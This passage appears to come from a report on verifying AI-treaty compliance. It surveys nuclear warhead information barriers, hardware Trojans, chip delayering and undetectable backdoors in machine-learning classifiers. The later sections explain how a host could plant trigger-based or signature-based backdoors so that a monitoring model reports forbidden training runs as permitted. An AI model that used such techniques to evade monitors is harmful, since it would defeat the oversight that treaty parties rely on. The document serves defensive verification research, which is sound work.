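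More layers also produce more false alarms. If six layers were independent and each gave a false alarm in 5% of months, at least one would do so in 26% of months, or about three times a year. The parties could respond to a single alarm with a question and require alarms from two layers before making a formal accusation. False accusations would then arise about once every two and a half years. If each layer caught 70% of violations, two or more would still detect a real violation 99% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, then to more intrusive checks, and finally to a pause or partial penalties.

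Such procedures did not save the INF Treaty. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) says this left the treaty vulnerable to violation. The United States came to believe that Russia had tested a banned missile, and began raising this in meetings in 2013. The meetings made little progress because Russia denied the charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The treaty's commission took up the dispute in 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

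Part of the difficulty was that the evidence came from secret sources. The Heritage Foundation's *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* reports that Washington withheld details to protect those sources, and that Russia used the lack of detail to reject the accusation. A state could show everyone the records from a jointly built device without exposing a spy. But the accused state could claim that the accuser had planted a back-door in the device to produce false records. That claim would be harder to make if the accused state's own computers had kept a matching copy, or if inspectors had found the same violation on the ground.

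## What jointly built warhead-inspection equipment showed

Records from a jointly built device can settle a dispute only if both states already trust the device. Since the late 1980s, nuclear laboratories have been trying to build a device that two rivals would trust, for a job much simpler than monitoring AI chips. The device has to confirm that a closed container holds a nuclear warhead, so that an inspector who sees the container go in for dismantling knows the host is destroying a real weapon.

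The plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a warhead gives off gamma rays. A detector outside the container can sort these by energy, and the resulting spectrum depends on which isotopes are inside, how much of each there is, and how they are arranged. An inspector who saw the spectrum could recognise a warhead, but could also work out part of its design.

Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. This is a processor in a sealed case that analyses the measurement, shows a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail, and then erases the data. Like the module for the missile silos, it reports a single bit. Some barriers check agreed attributes, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. Others compare the spectrum with a template, a measurement taken earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

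### A switch that turns the light green

A host that builds the barrier could add a few instructions that turn the light green whenever the spectrum contains a particular faint signal. It could then put a speck of the isotope that produces that signal in the container with each fake warhead. The inspector could test the device on real plutonium, on lead and on an empty box, and it would give the right answer every time.

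An inspector that builds the barrier could hide a memory chip in it to save the spectrum, then read the chip later at home. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that in thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a barrier that satisfied both sides.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. They wanted the IAEA to be able to verify plutonium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes, including pieces whose shape and composition were still secret.

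Experts from all three parties began working on the equipment in December 1997. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), written by a group that included Russian and IAEA staff, describes the main device, which combined a gamma-ray detector with a neutron counter. The device would check that an item contained plutonium, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons material, and that the plutonium weighed more than an agreed amount.

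To satisfy the host, the designers removed almost every way the device could store or send secrets. Its computers would have no hard drives and keep measurements only in memory that goes blank when the power is off. The operator would control it with a few simple switches, and metal shielding would block radio signals. If anyone opened the device during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog would cut the power, erasing the data.

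The designers gave the device an open mode to satisfy the inspector. When the device held unclassified plutonium, the inspector could look at the raw data and check that the device analysed them correctly. When it held secret plutonium, it would switch to a secure mode and show only yes or no. The watchdog sent only power to the measuring equipment, so a back-door in that equipment could not use a signal from the watchdog to detect the mode and activate only in secure mode.

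But tests on unclassified plutonium samples could miss a back-door. Langner and colleagues acknowledge that the samples could not truly represent the secret items, so a doctored device might give correct results for anything that looked like a test sample. As a partial remedy, they proposed a tool that imitates the electrical pulses from a detector, which an inspector could use to test the electronics with many simulated items without relying on the host's samples.

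American specialists built two prototypes. They demonstrated the first at Los Alamos in June 1999 and the second, which measured six attributes, the following summer to an audience that included Russian experts. Neither was very simple. In the second, according to Kütt and Glaser, four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them. Both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could not see diagnostic information, and Langner and colleagues report that the search for the causes took a lot of time. They suggested letting the host alone see error codes. This would help with repairs, but the inspector would have to check the host's new connection to the device.

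The three parties never used the equipment on the plutonium it was meant for. In September 2001 they reaffirmed a plan to have a version built in Russia, but they had not agreed on the minimum mass of plutonium. None of them had made a legal commitment either, according to Shea (2001) in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*. By the autumn of 2002 new administrations in Washington and Moscow had decided to end the Initiative, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. Scientists kept working on the device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but no treaty required it.

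The Initiative ended for political reasons before anyone could find out whether the device would work in practice. The Vienna Center quotes the lawyer Laura Rockwood's view that the Initiative proved the IAEA could verify even classified material without learning secrets. That is a fair claim about protecting the host's secrets. There was less progress on assuring inspectors that the device worked properly, since Langner and colleagues still listed confidence in its operation among their greatest challenges in 2001.

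### The device that Britain and Norway built

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing an information barrier together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping Norway learn how to make a weapon, so they developed the first version without any weapons data. They used cobalt-60, a common radioactive isotope, in place of plutonium, which let both teams discuss every detail freely.

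Britain and Norway agreed on one design, and each then built a prototype. Britain's came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norway's from its energy technology and defence research institutes. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) reports that both countries used standard commercial parts, arranged in modules so that an unauthorised change would be easy to see. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, and could then take the original away to examine it. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

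A later version measured real plutonium and checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed value. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes tests of the device in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, using samples of a few hundred grams. The team then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. They also wrote the software in two languages to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. One was Ada, which is relatively easy to read but needs a compiler, and the compiler could add a back-door as Thompson's did. The other was assembly language, which is harder to read. But because each line of assembly corresponds closely to one processor instruction, the program that translates it can be much simpler than a compiler.

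The two countries tested the cobalt version in June 2009 during a mock inspection in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing "Torland", a country dismantling a nuclear bomb, and Britain playing "Luvania", which sent the inspectors. The inspectors used the device four times as the mock bomb moved through the building, and it correctly showed a green light each time. Both teams reported high confidence in the outcome.

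That confidence is weak evidence about back-doors. Torland supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements. The two teams only pretended to authenticate and certify the device, and nobody had hidden a switch for the inspectors to find. According to the 2010 paper, the methods had obvious weaknesses, including seals that peeled off painted walls, and the device could confirm that the right material was in the container but not that the material had come from a bomb.

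A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, was less friendly. This time Norway inspected, and the British hosts had orders to put security first. They would not explain how the containers were made or provide plans of the building. The Norwegians therefore couldn't judge whether the hosts could fool the detector, and they left without a workable plan for using it. In the 2015 paper, the two governments stress that the device is a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

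The United States and Britain had similar trouble in a joint exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* cites a review by Los Alamos scientists, who reported friction because the inspectors had not expected to justify some of their authentication checks to the host. In a real inspection, the host could also learn from such an explanation which kinds of tampering the inspectors know how to find. The parties can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a fixed list of checks before the device arrives.

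### Letting the inspector choose at random

In the 2010 exercise, the British hosts supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection, according to UK government slides (2012). In random selection, as in the proposal for the seismic sensors, the host builds more units than it needs, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use and which to take apart.

Suppose the host delivers ten identical barriers. The inspector rolls dice to pick one for the inspection and four to take home, and leaves the other five as spares. A host that wants to cheat must decide how many to doctor before it knows the result. If it doctors one, there is a 10% chance that the inspector puts that one to use. If it doctors two, the chance that the inspector uses a doctored unit and takes only clean ones home is 11%:

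(2/10) × (5/9) ≈ 0.11.

Here 5/9 is the chance that the other doctored unit is among the five spares. If the host doctors three units, its chance of success falls to 8%. So its chance is never higher than 11%, and if it doctors two units, the inspector takes at least one of them home two times out of three.

The inspector has to choose a unit before the measurement, because the host won't release one that has handled secrets. Both sides then have to guard the chosen unit so that nobody swaps it. If the inspector builds the units, the host can use the same method to look for hidden memory chips.

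The calculation also assumes that whoever takes a unit apart will recognise a back-door. A host that was confident its back-door would go unnoticed could put it in all ten units, and random selection would then achieve nothing. The UK-Norway device used the ATmega2560, a small modern microcontroller that costs a few pounds, but even this chip is hard to check completely. (The next section explains how laboratories search for hidden circuits and how many chips they would need to examine.)

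### A processor from the 1970s

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to make the processor simple enough to check. Their 2015 barrier ran Linux on an 866-megahertz chip. For the next one they used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor runs at 1 megahertz and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed this processor under a microscope, mapped its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

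They also argued that the 6502, a 1970s processor, was unlikely to contain a useful back-door. A back-door needs to affect a particular calculation, and nobody in the 1970s could have known what program a warhead inspector would run decades later. The 6502 is also so slow, and the computer's memory so small, that a hidden program would have little processing time or space.

The computer counts the gamma rays picked up by a standard detector, sorts them into 12 energy groups and compares each group with a template. For each group, it takes the difference between the new count and the template's count, squares it and divides by the template's count. If the template has 10,000 gamma rays in a group and the new measurement has 10,100, that group scores 1, which is typical of random variation. A count of 10,500 would score 25. The computer then adds up the 12 scores. For two measurements of the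 same object, random variation should produce a total of around 12.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small laboratory sources. Cobalt-60 served as the genuine warhead, and the fake was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added. They measured each 150 times, at two to three minutes per measurement in inspection conditions. With the limit set at a total of 100, the device separated the genuine item from the fake. The program took up about 4,000 bytes, which an engineer could read instruction by instruction.

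The test showed that a very old processor is fast enough for the job, but it didn't include any attempt at sabotage. The historical argument applies only to the processor. Kütt and Glaser added two circuit boards of their own, which include a commercial chip that converts the detector's signal into numbers. A back-door in that chip could alter the readings before they reached the 6502. Factories still make 6502s, so a host could also produce a doctored one that looked old. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing the chip with the known circuit using X-ray microscopes, or finding a way to confirm its age. They also considered storing the program and the template on punched cards, so that anyone could see every bit. That suits the program, but the template contains secrets, so the host would have to keep the template's cards hidden.

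### Comparing two warheads without recording either

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the item under test is identical to a reference warhead. The survey *ZKPs* (2020) compares the method to photography. If the host has already exposed a film to the negative image of an object, adding the positive image turns the film an even grey.

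The method sends a beam of neutrons through the object and counts how many reach each detector behind it. Suppose 300 neutrons should reach one detector if the warhead is genuine. The host secretly loads this detector with 700 counts in advance, so the total after the measurement is 1,000. It loads the other detectors in the same way, so that a genuine warhead gives 1,000 at every detector. The inspector sees only these totals. If a fake lets 400 neutrons reach the first detector, the total is 1,100.

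The host could try to cheat by loading only 600 counts, to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must bring two loaded sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly decides which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test. If the host has loaded one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, the inspector will swap them half the time, putting the detector loaded with 600 behind the real warhead, where it reads 900. A cheating host therefore has a 50% chance of passing one round, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten.

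The loaded counts also have to vary at random. Neutron counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so a total of 1,000 should vary by about 32. If the host always loaded exactly 700, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, by about 17, and an inspector who saw many totals could work out the 300. The host avoids this by loading a number that varies around 700, as a real neutron count would.

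Philippe and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea on blocks of metal instead of warheads. Their detectors contained no electronics. Each held tiny droplets in a gel, and a neutron that hit a droplet could turn it into a bubble that stayed in place for counting. The experiment showed that the method could be used to tell whether two objects were the same without revealing their shape or material.

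*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), from MIT, argues that the original method cannot tell isotopes apart, so a host could copy a warhead's shape using uranium that is useless for weapons. Later designs address this problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an experiment that used neutron flight times to distinguish highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The design processes the signals with analogue circuits because nobody can yet inspect a modern digital chip completely.

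Zero-knowledge comparison, like the template method, needs a genuine reference warhead, because two identical fakes supplied by the host would match perfectly. Kütt and Glaser suggest that the inspector could choose a warhead at random from those mounted on missiles or aircraft, since a country is unlikely to arm its forces with fakes. A mismatch is also a risk for an honest host, because if workers set a warhead down slightly askew, the totals will no longer be uniform and the differences will reveal something about its shape.

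### How much of this applies to an AI monitor

An AI monitor would have to do much more than these devices. Kütt and Glaser's barrier handles about 2,000 gamma rays a second and keeps one byte for each, while the network card of a single AI machine can handle 50 million times as much data. The barrier's program is 4,000 bytes long, but a trained model with a billion parameters takes up about 2 billion bytes. Assuming 150 microseconds per multiplication, the barrier's 6502 processor would need nearly two days to run such a model once, even if the model fit in its memory.

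An AI monitor's task is also harder to define. *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (2024) describes a US project to find tools for proving that an arms-control device's program does exactly what it should and nothing more. Such a proof needs a precise statement of what the program should do. "Turn green if the total is below 100" is precise, but nobody has an equally precise definition of what a forbidden training run looks like in a chip's power readings.

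The Trilateral designers put their software on memory chips that nobody could rewrite, which was reasonable because plutonium will give off the same radiation in 50 years. An AI monitor would need updates, because training methods change every few months and a host that wants to cheat will look for new disguises. The parties would have to authenticate and certify the monitor again after each update.

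An AI monitor would be easier to test than the Trilateral device, which inspectors could never openly test on the kind of object it was built to check. The parties to an AI treaty could openly train their own small models, in permitted and forbidden ways, and see whether the monitor can distinguish them. This would catch ordinary mistakes but miss a back-door that responds to a secret trigger.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about the nuclear precedent. Baker studied treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear testing, and considered what they imply for checking large training runs with mechanisms built into AI chips. For each kind of treaty, the strongest verification system had no known major failures, although weaker earlier ones did.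 Iraq, for instance, came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear treaties have managed.

The preparation includes the demanding task of developing secure and affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing what they compute. The treaties in Baker's study relied mainly on satellites, seismic sensors, declarations and inspectors who made simple measurements, and no treaty has relied on an information barrier. The methods that succeeded therefore mostly avoided the problem of having a shared device handle secrets, and the projects that tackled this problem directly have not solved it.

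The problem may still be solvable. No treaty has required inspectors to confirm that warheads are genuine, so governments had little reason to finish the work, and the Trilateral Initiative ended because of a change in politics. Governments might put much more money and effort into a device that an AI treaty depended on. But Baker warns that in 2023 states were less willing to accept costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they gave AI a lower priority, though this could change as the dangers become more pressing.

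Baker also recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, as nuclear inspectors did when they moved from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. Britain and Norway also started with cobalt and moved to plutonium later. The first jointly built AI monitor could leave out the trained model and keep only the fixed rule that adds up chip-hours from the host's register, which is simple enough to run on a 6502 processor. Inspectors would still have to check by other means that the register was accurate. The 2009 and 2010 exercises also suggest testing the monitor early against a host that refuses to help, and paying a separate team to hide back-doors in it, neither of which was done in those exercises.

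## Can a finished chip be checked for hidden circuits?

The British and Norwegian exercises never tested whether inspectors could find a deliberately hidden back-door, but Endres Puschner's team in Bochum, Germany, has run such a test on chips. The team compared microscope images of four chips with design files in which a colleague had made 40 small changes. Without knowing what the changes were or where to look, the team found 37 of them, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The three it missed were all in the most advanced of the four chips, which was still far simpler than a modern AI chip.

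### How a Trojan gets into a chip

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni et al., 2013) lists several people who could add a hardware Trojan while engineers are designing a chip, including a malicious employee, a hacker and the supplier of a ready-made circuit block. Once the design is finished, the design company sends the factory a file that gives the exact shape of every layer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) points out that a single factory employee with access to this file could alter it, as could an outsider who intercepted it. The factory would then make the altered chips by its normal process.

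Someone can swap a finished chip for a doctored copy during equipment assembly or shipping. An internal NSA document that journalists published in 2014 describes staff opening intercepted boxes of network equipment to install surveillance implants, but it doesn't show that they changed any chips. In 2013, Becker and colleagues knew of no hardware Trojan outside academic research.

Comparing a chip with its design can reveal a change made at the factory or in transit. It can't reveal a Trojan that was already in the design, because the chip and the design will match. Baker and colleagues note that an inspector who distrusts the designer therefore has to check the design too. China's dispute with Nvidia, which a later section covers, is partly about a foreign designer. The comparison is much more useful if two states have designed the chip together and reviewed every part of it.

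### Why ordinary tests can miss a Trojan

Factories test chips by feeding in a set of inputs and checking the outputs. This finds manufacturing defects, but it can miss a Trojan that stays inactive until it receives a trigger the testers are very unlikely to try. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it.

An inspector can also compare a chip's power consumption with that of a chip known to be clean, since extra circuits use extra power. But Becker and colleagues ask where the inspector would get the clean chip, since none exists if the factory altered every copy.

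Becker and colleagues also showed that a Trojan doesn't need extra circuits. To make transistors, a factory adds tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, to certain areas of the silicon. The type of dopant determines how each area conducts electricity. Changing the type in a few places can make a logic gate give the same output whatever its input. The wiring and the shapes of the transistors stay the same, so the usual microscope inspection wouldn't reveal the change.

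They applied this idea to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce 128-bit numbers that nobody can predict. In the altered design, each number depended on only 32 random bits, so an ordinary computer could try all of the about 4.3 billion possibilities. The output still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness.

The generator also has a built-in self-test, which runs it on a fixed input and condenses the output into a short checksum. The altered generator passed this test because its wrong output still produced the right checksum. If a treaty device used such a generator to make its signing key, whoever planted the Trojan could guess the key and forge the device's reports.

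Their second example changed the power consumption of two gates in an encryption circuit. For some inputs, an altered gate used nearly twice as much energy as before. Every output remained correct, so no test of the circuit's logic could find the change. But someone who knew about it could work out the secret key by measuring the circuit's power use. The host of a monitoring device would be well placed to do this, because it supplies the device's electricity.

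A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that inspectors can see such changes after all. In an electron microscope image of the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, the contacts looked brighter or darker depending on the dopant below. Engineers already use this effect to find faults in chips, according to the paper's journal version. However, the experiment used a purpose-made chip, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that taking such images of a whole chip at consistently high quality would be difficult and expensive.

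### Taking a chip apart layer by layer

To inspect a chip by delayering, a technician removes one layer with chemicals or by grinding, photographs the layer underneath with an electron microscope, and repeats this down to the transistors. Software joins the images into a map of each layer and compares the maps with the design. Chip companies already use the method to investigate failures and settle disputes over intellectual property.

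Puschner's team examined only the lowest layers, which contain the transistors. Designers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job, such as flipping a bit. The team took several thousand images, lined them up with the design files and compared them cell by cell. They couldn't alter finished chips, so their colleague Thorben Moos altered the design files instead.

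In 24 of the 40 changes, six per chip, Moos swapped one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues later tried a new method on the same images. It compares the positions of the vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. The nanometre figures in the table are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean newer and finer processes.

| Generation | Swaps missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps missed by the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
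|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 of 6 | 136 | 0 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 of 6 | 11 | 0 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 0 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 swaps, but it raised many false alarms at 65 nm because it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together. Once the images were ready, checking the 28 nm chip with the new method took about a day of computing on a laptop and a few hours of manual work.

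The 2023 comparison gave about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, or about one for every 3,000 cells. Ruhr University Bochum quotes Puschner's team as calling this a very good rate, and it is for chips of this size. But at the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would give more than 300,000 false alarms. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need nearly three years of full-time work.

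Image quality also matters more as chips get finer. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The Bochum team thought a clean room, specialised microscopes and better software might help them find the swaps they had missed. The 28 nm process dates from around 2011. AI chips now use processes several generations newer, and neither study tested those.

### Cells that look the same

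Some cells with different functions look identical, so better microscopes would not solve the whole problem. Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove flaws in individual images. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that matched. A pair with 16 vias in total, of which 12 lined up, would score 0.75.

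The average score was about 0.36 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip. Five pairs at 28 nm scored a perfect 1, as did one at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. In most of these pairs, the two cells do opposite jobs. For example, one passes on the bit it receives and the other reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs "invisible inversions" and think the problem will get worse in newer generations, though they had only one 28 nm chip to judge from.

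Puschner's team had looked for changes that were not chosen to be especially hard to see. To test what a better-informed saboteur could do, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in a 28 nm version of Ibex, an open-source processor, and three in a 65 nm version. The processor then gave every program full privileges. In a monitoring device, such a change could let even a minor program read the signing key.

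The researchers did not manufacture the altered processors. A tester would notice this Trojan as soon as a program did something it had no permission to do. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would need many more swaps.

Designers can prevent these swaps by not using the cells in question. Leaving out the nine types of cell in the five identical 28 nm pairs made the processor's circuits only 0.013% larger and raised its power use by only 0.022%. A saboteur at the factory could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The parties to a treaty could easily adopt this rule for a chip they designed together.

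The rule would stop only one kind of attack. Dorschel and colleagues assumed that the design was honest and that the saboteur could only swap cells from the factory's normal library. They acknowledge that no practical defence works against a factory that can change anything, including the dopants. This is a good reason to have staff from both sides in the factory, as Aarne and Petrie propose, rather than rely on inspecting the chips afterwards.

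### What an inspector can't do with a leading-node chip

Delayering destroys the chip, and Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image a whole leading-node chip (one made with the newest manufacturing process). X-rays can show fine details inside a chip, but so far this has required a particle accelerator. Researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of about 4 nanometres in 2024, but on a tiny piece cut from a chip. Infrared light can pass through the back of an intact chip, but its wavelength is too long to show single transistors.

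Nobody can prove that two chips are identical, even if each chip can identify itself using tiny random differences that arise in manufacturing. An inspector can use these differences to confirm that a chip is the same one that left the factory, but not that its circuits match those of the chips the inspector destroyed.

### Destroying a random sample

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that inspectors delayer a random sample of chips to get statistical evidence about the rest. Inspectors would check that each sampled chip's layout matches the one the designer declared, and that the declared layout produces the declared circuit and nothing else.

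As with Cankaya's random checks, a sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip if 1% of the chips are altered. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, the chance falls to 3%, and inspectors would have to destroy about 30,000 chips to get back to 95%.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip. If they recognised only half, as with the swaps at 28 nm in 2023, 300 samples would catch an alteration present in 1% of chips about 78% of the time. Even 78% is too optimistic if the saboteur used an invisible inversion, because the same microscope would miss it in every chip.

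Knowing how factories print chips could help inspectors choose better samples. A factory prints each layer through a mask, which works like a stencil. The mask for a small chip may hold 100 copies side by side, and a saboteur could alter just one of them, so that 1% of the finished chips contain the Trojan. Inspectors who knew each chip's position on the mask could check every copy by destroying 100 chips, one from each position. This works only if the factory used the same masks throughout, and it doesn't protect against someone replacing a chip later.

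Delayering a modern chip is slow because it can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by working in parallel. Inspectors could grind 100 copies of the chip down, each to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at once. They could also photograph several copies of the same layer together to reduce noise, and scan each layer with many electron beams. Baker and colleagues accept that this would be expensive.

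The cost is even higher if only some of the chips are altered. A chip that inspectors have ground down to layer 40 provides no evidence about the other 99 layers. If a Trojan changes only one layer and inspectors don't know which, they would need 300 samples of every layer for the 95% chance, so they would have to destroy 30,000 chips. At roughly $30,000 for a high-end AI chip, that would cost $900 million. For a $10 security chip, it would cost $300,000.

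Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning only the part of a chip that handles security, such as the circuits that store keys and check software, which would greatly reduce the work. But inspectors would have to trace the connections from these circuits to the rest of the chip, because the scanned circuits could be a decoy that the chip doesn't use. They might also have to scan the memory that holds the first program the chip runs at startup, since malicious firmware could falsely report that it was clean.

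### When one altered chip is enough

Aarne and Petrie pointed out that sampling is weak against the theft of secrets, which may take only one altered chip. Harack and colleagues give the example of a sealed pod whose AI chips exchange unencrypted data. An altered chip inside the pod could read what the others send and, if it had a way past the enclosure, leak it. If every monitoring device used the same signing key, one altered device could leak the key, and whoever received it could forge reports from all the others. One altered chip would also be enough if it added up the chip-hours for a whole data centre, or if it could send an order to switch off other chips.

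The designers can avoid some of these situations. They can give each device its own key and have several chips from different suppliers add up the chip-hours separately. They can also encrypt the data that passes between AI chips, although this may slow the chips down. A saboteur would then need to alter more chips, so sampling would be more likely to find an altered one.

### Older chips for the trusted part

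If the AI chips stay in sealed enclosures outside the trust boundary, only the monitoring device's own chips need checking, and these could be made with an older manufacturing process. Harack and colleagues say that engineers can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, and they cite work on Intel's 1993 Pentium processor. They expect chips that inspectors can check directly to be slower, especially compared with the latest AI chips and the networking chips that connect them, but give no figures.

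Rough calculations suggest that an older chip could do much of an AI monitor's work. A Pentium could do at most about 66 million arithmetic operations a second. A small classifier with 10 million parameters needs about 20 million operations for each reading, so a Pentium could process about three readings a second. A classifier with a billion parameters would take about half a minute per reading.

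A 28 nm chip could do far more. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm AI chip in use from 2015, could do up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. It could load a billion-parameter model from memory about 30 times a second and process many readings each time. Some 28 nm Bitcoin-mining chips computed more than 10 billion double hashes a second. That is enough arithmetic to hash a network card's 100 gigabytes a second several times over, though getting that much data into the chip would be harder.

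An older chip is least suited to repeating the work of a large AI model. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 50 times as fast as the first TPU at similar arithmetic, so a trusted chip from the first TPU's generation could repeat at most about 2% of a Blackwell chip's work. That would not be enough to check every computation, but it may be enough for random checks. Petrie and Aarne propose repeating the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units, which is only about 0.5% of the chip's work.

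But a chip as powerful as the first TPU is much harder to inspect than a Pentium. It probably has more than a billion transistors, compared with the Pentium's 3.1 million, and it comes from the generation in which Dorschel and colleagues found the most identical-looking cells. A billion-parameter model also needs separate memory chips, which are hard to inspect too, although the processor could detect altered data by keeping hashes of what it stored. The parties could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a classifier small enough to fit inside a simple chip, if such a classifier is accurate enough.

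## Can a trained model be checked for hidden triggers?

Even if both sides have fully inspected the monitoring device's chips, the trained model that runs on them could still contain a back-door. Suppose the model reads records of a data centre's power use and flags every forbidden training run unless the record contains a certain pattern, such as a particular sequence of odd and even numbers in 64 successive readings. A host that knew this trigger could run small dummy jobs to nudge its readings into the right sequence, and the model would report the forbidden run as permitted.

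An inspector normally tests a classifier by giving it records whose correct labels are known and counting its mistakes. This test would almost certainly miss the trigger, just as factory tests can miss a hardware Trojan that activates only on one 64-bit number. A random record has one chance in 2^64 of containing the pattern, so the chance that a billion test records would include it is only about 1 in 18 billion.

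By the 3/n rule, a long run of correct answers shows that the model rarely misses typical records. But a host that wants to cheat needs only one kind of record that the model misses, because it can produce that kind whenever it likes instead of picking records at random.

### A signature check inside the model

A fixed pattern is risky for the saboteur because an inspector who finds it in one record can search for it in all the others. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a saboteur can plant a back-door that doesn't rely on a fixed pattern. Their first construction adds a digital signature check to an existing classifier. The doctored classifier treats one part of each record as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the readings, as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is invalid,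 as it is in practically every ordinary record, the doctored classifier returns the original classifier's answer. If the signature is valid, it returns whatever answer the saboteur wants.

The model contains only the public key, and the saboteur keeps the private key. To find a record that triggers the back-door, a tester would have to forge a signature. If forgery is impossible in practice, so is finding the trigger by testing.

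This result applies to classifiers of any design. Testers who can only submit records and see the answers can't find even one record on which the doctored classifier and the original disagree. Catching the host using the back-door helps less than it would with a fixed pattern, because each signature is valid only for its own message. An inspector who has collected 100 triggering records still can't produce one with a new message.

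Testers who can see the model's weights can't produce a triggering record either, but they may notice that the model contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the check. They showed that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so the check could be a small part of a large model.

### Testers who can see the weights

The second construction hides a back-door even from testers who can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, but it works only for two simple kinds of network. In both, a first layer of random weights converts each record into a list of numbers called features, and training adjusts only the final layer, which combines the features into a score. One kind calculates its features with cosines, and the other uses a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

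The saboteur runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only when choosing the random weights. These weights look random, but the saboteur has built a secret key into them. In the cosine network, adding this key to any record reverses the sign of every feature.

Suppose a record has two features, 0.6 and 0.3, and the final layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. The score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.9, and a positive score means "forbidden". Each feature is a cosine, which changes sign when its angle increases by half a turn. The saboteur has chosen the random weights so that adding the small key hardly changes the record but turns every angle by about that much. The features become −0.6 and −0.3, the score becomes −0.9, and the model outputs "permitted".

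To detect this back-door, a tester would have to distinguish the doctored weights from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient way of doing so for the cosine network would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption methods depend on these problems being hard. The proof for the other network relies on a different problem, finding a hidden cluster in a random web of connections. Mathematicians believe that both kinds of problem are hard but haven't proved it.

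Unlike the back-door that uses a signature check, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who obtains the same record with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use the key on any other record.

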